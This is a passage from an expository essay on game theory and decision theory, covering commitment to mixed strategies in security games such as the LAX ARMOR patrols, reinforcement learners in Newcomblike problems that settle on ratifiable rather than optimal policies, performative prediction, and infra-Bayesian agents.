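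Conitzer and Korzhyk, in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, merge the separate programs into one whose unknowns are the probabilities of each pair of acts. The leader draws a pair, performs her own part and tells the follower his, and the constraints ensure that he does best by following the advice. If her own part also had to be her best choice, the solution would be her best correlated equilibrium. Commitment removes that requirement, so she does at least as well. With two players, she never needs to vary the advice, so an ordinary mixed commitment is enough.

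### Why the best mixture is fragile

In both invented examples, the best p is exactly where the follower is indifferent. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that this is typical. When payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the leader has exactly one best commitment with probability one. It is either a pure act that is safe from ties or a mixture they call unstable, at which the follower has another best reply that is worse for the leader.

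As long as the follower's reply stays the same, the leader's payoff is linear in her probabilities, so it is highest at a corner of the region where that reply is best. Any corner that isn't a pure act lies on the border with another reply's region, where the two replies would give the leader the same payoff only by coincidence.

The two payoffs differ by 8.75 for the inspector and about 1.4 for the airport. Bulinski and colleagues also show that such gaps are rarely negligible. If the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between −W and W, and W is large, the probability that her best commitment is a mixture with a gap of at most Δ is at most a constant times Δ/W. Zero-sum games are an exception, because all of the follower's best replies give the leader the same payoff.

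In generic games, a leader can get as close as she likes to her best payoff even if the follower breaks ties against her, so earlier work by von Stengel and Zamir seemed to make ties unimportant. The airport, for example, could use p = 0.62 and average −2.48. But Bulinski and colleagues warn that a leader who stays very close to the border is exposed to a follower who gives up a little of his own payoff, perhaps by mistake, and the logit firm is such a follower.

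They recommend robust methods, in which the leader assumes that the follower may choose any reply whose payoff is within δ of his best and prepares for the one that hurts her most. For the inspector, this means keeping p above (1+δ)/4. If δ is 0.2, the limit is 0.30, where the logit firm still violates 12% of the time. Her best rate of 0.395 corresponds to a δ of about 0.58. The leader therefore has to choose δ based on how large the follower's mistakes are and how much they hurt her.

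### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used this kind of calculation since August 2007. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program that randomises checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols inside the terminals. ARMOR models several types of attacker with different payoffs, who observe the police's mixed strategy and then choose a target. The program computes the police's best commitment and draws daily schedules from it.

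The police's earlier schedule was easier to exploit. According to *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010), the police used to operate one checkpoint a day, leave it in place all day and repeat a fixed sequence of locations. An observer who had learned the sequence knew where the checkpoint would be, so each location's probability was effectively 0 or 1.

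Taylor and colleagues found that, in the model, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR protected the airport better than six teams scheduled uniformly at random. This comparison assumes that attackers respond optimally and that the payoffs, which came from sessions with security experts, are right. When the researchers quadrupled the police's loss from a successful attack, the best schedules for one and three checkpoints stayed the same, and the schedule for two changed slightly. Other errors in the payoffs could have a larger effect.

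In tests of the tie-breaking assumption, the police's payoff was similar whether the attacker broke ties in their favour, at random or against them. This is consistent with the theorem about unstable mixtures, which concerns typical games. The interests of police and attackers may be opposed enough to make the airport's game resemble a zero-sum one.

Experiments with people examined the assumption that the other side replies perfectly. In a game, participants tried to steal treasure that pirates guarded according to a mixed strategy, and they earned money according to their results. The experimenters varied the payoffs and how much of the strategy participants could see, from none to all of it. ARMOR's schedules did better than uniform ones in every condition, often by a wide margin. Schedules designed to exploit human weaknesses did better still against some participants, as the logit example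 would suggest.

The evidence from the airport itself is weaker. In January 2009, seven checkpoint stops turned up firearms, including 22 in a single stop. Taylor and colleagues call these figures encouraging but not conclusive. There is no comparable figure for a month without ARMOR, and a larger budget had also let the police run more checkpoints at once. A trial that switched the program off on some days would be impractical and possibly unethical. Deterrence is even harder to measure, because nobody can count the attacks that didn't happen.

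Fare inspection is easier to study, since fare evasion is common. In *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014) planned patrols on the Los Angeles Metro. Interruptions can make a fixed schedule useless, so their plans specify what officers should do next from wherever they end up. Delle Fave and colleagues then tested the method on real trains, and report that the results supported their model and showed a benefit from game-theoretic patrols.

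### Followers who can't see the probability

ARMOR assumes that attackers know the police's probabilities exactly, but real attackers may have watched only briefly or not at all. If they haven't watched, the simultaneous-move game seems more appropriate, and the defender would have to know which game she was in before choosing p.

In many security problems, the inspector doesn't need to know whether the attacker can observe her inspection probabilities. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) studies games in which an attacker chooses one target and each side cares only about which target he attacks and whether it is defended. If a patrol that can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set, every optimal commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy for the defender.

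The dog team is an example. The defender should use p = 8/13 in both games, but she does better if the attacker is watching. She averages −2.46 under commitment and −2.86 in the simultaneous game, where the attacker chooses A with probability 2/7.

In experiments without the assumption about patrols, Korzhyk and colleagues found that the optimal commitment was still an equilibrium strategy in most games, but this no longer held when an attacker could hit several targets. The defender then has to consider how likely the attacker is to be watching. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011) make this uncertainty part of the game in *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability*. Their algorithm alternates between solving for a Nash equilibrium and an optimal commitment. They prove that it finishes in a finite number of steps, and it ran quickly on games of reasonable size.

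A small chance of being observed can be enough to keep an inspector to the inspection probability she announced. Suppose the firm sees her actual probability, p, with probability s and otherwise relies on what it expects. If it expects 1/4, it can comply without seeing p. If she cuts p to 0, she saves 0.25 when the firm doesn't see the change but loses 9.75 when it does, because the firm then violates. She therefore keeps p at 1/4 if s is at least 0.025. Other equilibria remain possible. A firm that expects 1/4 but hasn't seen p is indifferent between complying and violating, and may violate about a fifth of the time, which can lower her average payoff to −2.

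A firm may also have to estimate p from a short record. Suppose it watches for ten days and violates if the inspector came on fewer than a quarter of them (at most two). At p = 1/4, it sees two or fewer visits 53% of the time, and the inspector averages about −4.8, even though the firm never misjudges the payoffs. Her best p is about 0.63, at which she averages about −0.68. If the firm watches for 100 days, her best p falls to about 0.38, and she averages about −0.40. She could avoid most of the extra visits by publishing her rate in a form the firm can verify, because the firm would then not need to estimate it.

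## Learning a mixing probability by trial

The inspector could calculate her best rate because she knew how the firm would respond to each p. An agent that doesn't know f has to learn by trial, and the usual learning methods often lead it to a ratifiable p instead of the best one.

Bell and colleagues study this problem in what they call Newcomblike decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the reward and the next state depend on the current state and the agent's act. In a Newcomblike decision process, they can also depend directly on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its acts. For example, other drivers can learn to cut off self-driving cars that drive carefully, and Bell and colleagues cite reports of people doing this.

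The model allows any response to the policy, not just a Stackelberg follower's best reply. Most drivers probably don't reason rationally about rare events such as crashes, and they know a car's policy only roughly. In the simplest case there is one state, so the agent faces the same choice repeatedly. If it has two acts, its policy is just p.

### Why a learner that scores acts ends up two-boxing

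Q-learning is a common method in which the agent keeps a score for each act. After each round, the agent moves the chosen act's score part of the way towards the reward it received. With a learning rate of 0.1, for example, a score of 6 becomes 6.4 after a reward of 10. If there are several states, the agent first adds the discounted score of the best act in the next state to the reward. The agent mostly takes the act with the highest score but sometimes tries the others.

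Bell and colleagues apply this to a small version of Newcomb's problem. The opaque box contains 10 with probability p, where p is the agent's probability of one-boxing, and the transparent box contains 5. One-boxing therefore pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 5 + 10p, so

V(p) = p·10p + (1−p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

| p | Average reward of one-boxing | Average reward of two-boxing | V(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
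| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing in every row, so the agent learns to two-box more often. Both scores then fall, because the predictor fills the box less often, but two-boxing still pays 5 more. The agent would earn 10 a round by always one-boxing but ends up earning 5.

The effect is easy to see in a softmax learner, which earns less as it acts more consistently on what it has learned. It chooses each act with probability proportional to e^(score/temperature), so it chooses almost at random at a high temperature and concentrates on the act with the higher score as the temperature falls. Once its scores are accurate, it one-boxes with probability 0.27 at a temperature of 5 and earns 6.3 a round. At a temperature of 1, it one-boxes less than 1% of the time and earns 5.03.

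Bell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Suppose a learner keeps trying every act, almost always takes an act with the highest score in the long run, and settles on a policy. Its scores then approach the true average rewards under that policy. If the policy still took an act with a lower average reward than another, that act's score would eventually fall below the other's and the policy would change. The policy the learner settles on must therefore be ratifiable. When rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, a ratifiable policy always exists, but the learner may not reach one.

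A learner that stops exploring can settle on more policies, because it may never discover that another act earns more. Bell and colleagues call a policy weakly ratifiable if all the acts it uses have equal payoffs. Any policy that always chooses the same act, such as one-boxing, meets this condition. A learner that always one-boxes earns 10 a round, so exploring makes it worse off in this problem.

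But giving up exploration doesn't help in Bell and colleagues' two-act example, where one act's reward is always 1 higher than the other's and the best p, 101/200, yields 0.50 a round. That policy mixes acts with unequal rewards, so it isn't even weakly ratifiable. A learner that keeps exploring can settle only on the higher-reward act, which yields −24 a round. One that stops exploring might also settle on the other act, which yields −25.

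### When scoring acts is enough

These failures depend on what the predictor foresees. If it foresees the act itself, one-boxing always yields a reward of 10 and two-boxing a reward of 5, and Q-learning easily finds the better act. Bell and colleagues note that the problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a different learner that also one-boxes when its reward depends on the act it takes. It considers many hypotheses, each recommending an act and promising a reward. If a hypothesis repeatedly promises more than the learner expects to get, the learner must keep testing it and may reject it only if the rewards fall far enough short of the promises. One way to build such a learner is to hold an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth.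 The winner chooses the act, pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money.

In Newcomb's problem, a hypothesis that recommends one-boxing and promises a million dollars breaks even, while one that recommends two-boxing and promises $1,001,000 loses a million whenever it wins the auction. The learner does not estimate what the other act would have paid. If its options were values of p instead of acts, the same procedure would score policies and could also handle a distribution predictor.

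Many learning methods do ask what the other act would have paid. They aim to minimise regret, which is the difference between what the learner earned and what the best single act would have earned under the same conditions. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this can be the wrong aim, using a problem in which one-boxing is worth 1/4 + p/2 and two-boxing is worth p/4 more than that. The average reward is

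V(p) = 1/4 + p/2 + (1−p)p/4,

which rises from 0.25 at p = 0 to 0.75 at p = 1. The regret is p²/4, because the learner misses an extra p/4 each time it one-boxes. A learner that minimises regret therefore always two-boxes and gets the lowest possible reward. It has no regret only because its policy has made both acts equally poor.

### Learners that settle well, badly or not at all

A learner that scores acts can find the best policy if that policy is ratifiable. Bell and colleagues tested this on a version of Death in Damascus in which Death matches the traveller's odds. Escaping Death is worth 10, being found in Damascus 0, and being found in Aleppo 5. If the traveller goes to Aleppo with probability p, staying in Damascus is worth 10p and going to Aleppo is worth 10 − 5p. These are equal at p = 2/3, the only ratifiable choice. It is also the best choice, because the expected value V(p)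 = 20p − 15p² peaks there. The ratifiable and best choices coincide because escaping is worth the same in either city, so the gap in the formula for matching odds is zero.

The ratifiable choice is also self-correcting here. If the traveller goes to Aleppo more than two thirds of the time, Damascus has the higher expected value, and he shifts back. To test whether a learner would find this mixture, Bell and colleagues ran a softmax learner for 5,000 rounds with temperature 1/n^k in round n, so a larger k means faster cooling. They counted a run as successful if the learner's score for Aleppo was at least 5.5 at the end. The true value is 6.67 at the best mixture but only 5 for a traveller who always goes to Aleppo. They used 20,000 runs for most values of k and 510,000 for each value tested between 0.5 and 0.55, where the success rate has a kink. The learner converged reliably as long as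 the temperature fell slowly enough.

The way a learner explores also matters. An epsilon-greedy learner takes the act with the highest score except for a small fraction ε of the time, so in the original, symmetric Death in Damascus it can't settle on the even mixture, which is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. It might still visit each city half the time over a long period by switching back and forth, but Death responds to the probabilities the traveller uses in each round. If ε is 0.01, Death's odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the city the traveller currently prefers, and the traveller earns about 0.2 a round, compared with 5 for a true even mixture.

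In loss-averse rock, paper, scissors, convergence would itself be harmful. The opponent draws from the same probabilities as the learner, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. A learner that always plays rock always draws and gets 0. If it plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, s and t, it wins and loses equally often, and its average payoff is −9(rs + st + tr). This is lowest, at −3, when each probability is one third, so the even mixture is the worst possible policy. It is also the only ratifiable one. Always playing rock, for example, is not ratifiable, because paper would do better against an opponent who always plays rock.

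Bell and colleagues believe, but haven't proved, that neither a slowly cooling softmax learner nor an epsilon-greedy one converges in this game. In their simulations, the epsilon-greedy learner used each move for a while and then switched, and these periods grew longer. After playing mostly rock, for instance, it found that paper had the best record. This learner is better off cycling, because with ε = 0.01 it almost always draws and loses only about 0.09 a round on average.

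Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three acts, the Repellor Problem, in which a softmax learner can't reach the only ratifiable policy. That policy, the even mixture, is also the best, worth about 2 a round. Near it, an act's reward rises as the learner chooses that act more often, so any small imbalance grows. Any policy that gives some act a probability below a quarter is worth less than 1/3 a round. Bell and colleagues prove that the softmax learner almost surely never settles on a policy.

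| Problem | Best policy and its value | Only ratifiable policy and its value | Learner that scores acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | always one-box: 10 | always two-box: 5 | can settle only on two-boxing |
| Two acts differing by 1 | p = 101/200: 0.50 | better-paying act: −24 | can settle only on that act |
| Asymmetric Death in Damascus | Aleppo 2/3 of the time: 6.67 | the same | settles there if it cools slowly |
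| Loss-averse rock, paper, scissors | any pure act: 0 | even mixture: −3 | seems to cycle |
| Repellor Problem | even mixture: about 2 | the same | softmax learner never settles |

Bell and colleagues still think these methods are a good starting point for practical use. The methods are well developed, and most of a car's surroundings respond only to what the car does, so the policy itself matters in only part of the problem.

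### The missing term in the policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities directly, without scores. They use sampled acts to estimate the slope of the average reward, V(p), and then change p in the direction that increases the estimated reward. The ordinary estimate does not solve the problem because it leaves out the reaction effect.

With two acts, the agent can estimate the slope as follows. If it takes the first act, it records the reward divided by p. If it takes the second, it records minus the reward divided by 1 − p. Dividing by the probabilities corrects for how often it takes each act, so the average of these records is the mean reward of the first act minus that of the second. In the small Newcomb problem, this average is

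10p − (5 + 10p) = −5.

The true slope of V is +5. When p rises by 0.01, the predictor fills the box 0.01 more often, which adds 0.1 to the average reward whichever act the agent takes. The estimate omits this effect, which is worth 10 per unit of p. An agent that follows the estimate therefore keeps lowering p, and V with it, until it always two-boxes.

More data from the same policy would not help. While p stays at 0.5, the box is full half the time whether the agent one-boxes or two-boxes. The agent can learn from the record how much each act pays at p = 0.5, but it has to change p to learn how often the box would be full at p = 0.6.

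### Trying several values of p

The simplest remedy is to score whole policies. The agent uses one value of p for many rounds, records its average reward, and does the same with another value. In the small Newcomb problem, p = 0.4 earns 7 a round and p = 0.6 earns 8. Dividing the difference in reward, 1, by the difference in p, 0.2, gives the correct slope of 5.

This works only if the other side responds to each trial value. Suppose the agent alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 every day, and the predictor knows only the average, 0.5. The box is full half the time on both kinds of day, so the agent earns 8 with p = 0.4 and 7 with p = 0.6. It calculates a slope of −5, the same wrong answer as before. The trial with self-driving cars had this flaw, because other drivers didn't know which style the car was using that day. A manufacturer would have to keep each style on the road until drivers had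 got used to it.

Chance makes the comparison slow when the two values of p are close together. To estimate the slope with a standard error of 1, the agent needs about 1,500 rounds at each of 0.4 and 0.6, but about 156,000 at each of 0.49 and 0.51. However, values further apart may give a misleading slope if V curves between them.

The agent can estimate f instead of estimating V directly. It records how often the box is full at several values of p, fits a curve, and substitutes the curve into V(p) = U(p, f(p)). To do this, it must know the payoffs and observe what the other side did. If the payoffs later change but the other side's response to p doesn't, the agent can recalculate the best p without new trials. However, it may fit the wrong curve. For Dorothea, a straight line through the right endpoints would have made the best p, 0.88, appear worse than either pure act.

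### Predictions that change what they predict

Researchers who build predictive models face the same choice between a ratifiable solution and the best one. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When a model becomes less accurate after deployment, developers usually retrain it on new data. But the previous model influenced those data, and the retrained model will influence the data collected after it is deployed.

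"Performatively stable" and "performatively optimal" mean the same for models as for policies. A model is stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use leaves it unchanged. The optimal model is the one with the lowest average error when each model is measured on the data that result from its own use.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each toss comes with a visible sign X, either +1 or −1. The forecaster chooses a number θ and predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The true probability of heads is 1/2 + μX + εθX, so it shifts by a fraction ε of any change in the forecast. If the forecaster minimises the average squared error, the stable choice is θ = μ/(1−ε) and the optimal choice is θ = μ/(1−2ε).

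Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. A forecaster who starts at θ = 0 and retrains repeatedly moves to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches the stable value of 0.25. At that value, she predicts heads with probability 0.75 when X is +1, which matches the true probability, and her average squared error is 0.1875. At the optimal θ of 1/3, she predicts heads with probability 0.833 when X is +1, although the true probability is only 0.767. Her error is still lower, at 0.1833, because her exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Retraining never leads her to θ = 1/3, because her forecasts there are more extreme than the observed frequencies.

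The loss from stopping at the stable point is small in this example, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that it often is. Their proof assumes that, on fixed data, the error curves upwards by at least a certain amount as the model's parameters move away from their best values. It also assumes that the error varies only gradually with the data, and the data only gradually with the model. Every stable model is then close to every optimal one, and the maximum distance between them shrinks as the data respond less to the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise describes the stable point as a good approximation to the optimum under certain assumptions.

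This guarantee doesn't carry over to mixing probabilities. With q fixed, an agent's expected utility is linear in p, with no curvature, so the ratifiable p can be far from the best one, as in Newcomb's problem. Repeated retraining may also never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a linear loss in which retraining jumps between the two ends of the range forever, however weak the response. The kicker who recalculates his best side each season does the same.

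The difference also matters when people deliberately adapt to a model. If loan applicants change their records to look creditworthy, the bank is in the inspector's position. Perdomo and colleagues show that the classifier the bank would choose as a Stackelberg leader is the performatively optimal one.

### Methods that look for the optimum

Finding the optimum is harder than finding a stable point, partly because the error a model produces after deployment can have several low points even if its error on fixed data has only one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives conditions on the loss and the response under which there is only one low point, so a search that keeps moving downhill reaches the best model. The paper also presents algorithms that use what the forecaster knows about the form of the response. These need less data than methods that only compare the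 results of different models.

A comparable method for reinforcement learning came later. The algorithm in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* tries policies slightly to either side of the current one, each in the environment that policy produces. It estimates the slope from the differences in their results and takes a small step uphill. This extends the comparison of p = 0.4 with p = 0.6 to many states and acts. In simulations, the algorithm outperformed repeated retraining.

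The proof that this algorithm finds the optimum depends on an entropy bonus, an extra reward for choosing unpredictably. The bonus must be large relative to how strongly the environment responds to the policy, but a large bonus also changes which policy is best. In the small Newcomb problem, a bonus with weight 5 would lower the best p from 1 to about 0.73. The method can also need many trials. The bound on the number of trials grows roughly with the fourth power of the accuracy required, so halving the permitted error could take about 16 times as many.

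*Performative Policy Gradient*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, addresses the missing term by deriving a version of the policy-gradient formula for environments that respond to the policy. It proves that an algorithm based on this formula converges to the optimum for softmax policies. In its experiments, the algorithm did better than ordinary policy-gradient methods and methods that aim for stability.

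Much less is known about several agents learning at once. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that each follow their own policy gradient in a class of games where a single function tracks every player's gains from changing policy. It shows that the agents approach a performatively stable equilibrium, so each agent may still be failing to account for the reaction effect.

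### Infra-Bayesian agents and Newcomb's problem

An agent may also have to choose p before it has learned f. A Bayesian agent would assign probabilities to the possible responses and average over them. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents that have no good basis for some of these probabilities. Such an agent keeps a set of hypotheses, values each policy by its lowest expected reward under any hypothesis in the set, and chooses the policy with the highest value.

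Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent of this kind and tried it on Newcomb's problem. The transparent box contains $1, and the opaque box contains $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. The predictor reads p and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2A − 1) + (1 − A), where A is its accuracy. The expected payoff is then

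V(p) = 10(p(2A − 1) + 1 − A) + 1 − p,

which has a slope of 20A − 11. Two-boxing is therefore best if A is below 0.55 and one-boxing if A is above it. The agent calculated the value of each p on a grid and chose the highest. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, it switched from two-boxing to one-boxing at the right accuracy. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach also finds the optimum in the asymmetric Death in Damascus and in the coordination game.

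The experimenters gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that it can learn how a predictor responds. They acknowledge that there was nothing left to learn. With only one hypothesis, the worst case is also the expected case, so the agent was maximising V(p). Aryal and colleagues say that it one-boxes for the right reason and that an EDT agent doesn't, but an EDT agent choosing p would make the same calculation.

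The worst-case rule made a difference in their other experiments, where the rewards didn't depend on the agent's policy. In one, the agent chose repeatedly between two slot machines. In risky worlds, the machine that usually paid better occasionally lost the agent 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent whose prior probability of a risky world was 1% had a median regret of about 610, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% were risky, matching that prior, the Bayesian agent's median regret was 0.4, and the infra-Bayesian agent's was 39.6.

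The worst-case rule can favor mixing when the predictor's accuracy is unknown. Suppose the agent in the $10 problem knows only that A is between 0.5 and 0.9. Always one-boxing guarantees an average of $5, the result if A is 0.5, and always two-boxing guarantees $2, the result if A is 0.9. With p = 1/2, the predictor fills the box half the time whatever its accuracy, so the agent averages $5.50. No other p guarantees as much. But if A is really 0.9, always one-boxing would earn an average of $9, and an agent that keeps p at 1/2 will never find this out, because the box is full equally often for every A.
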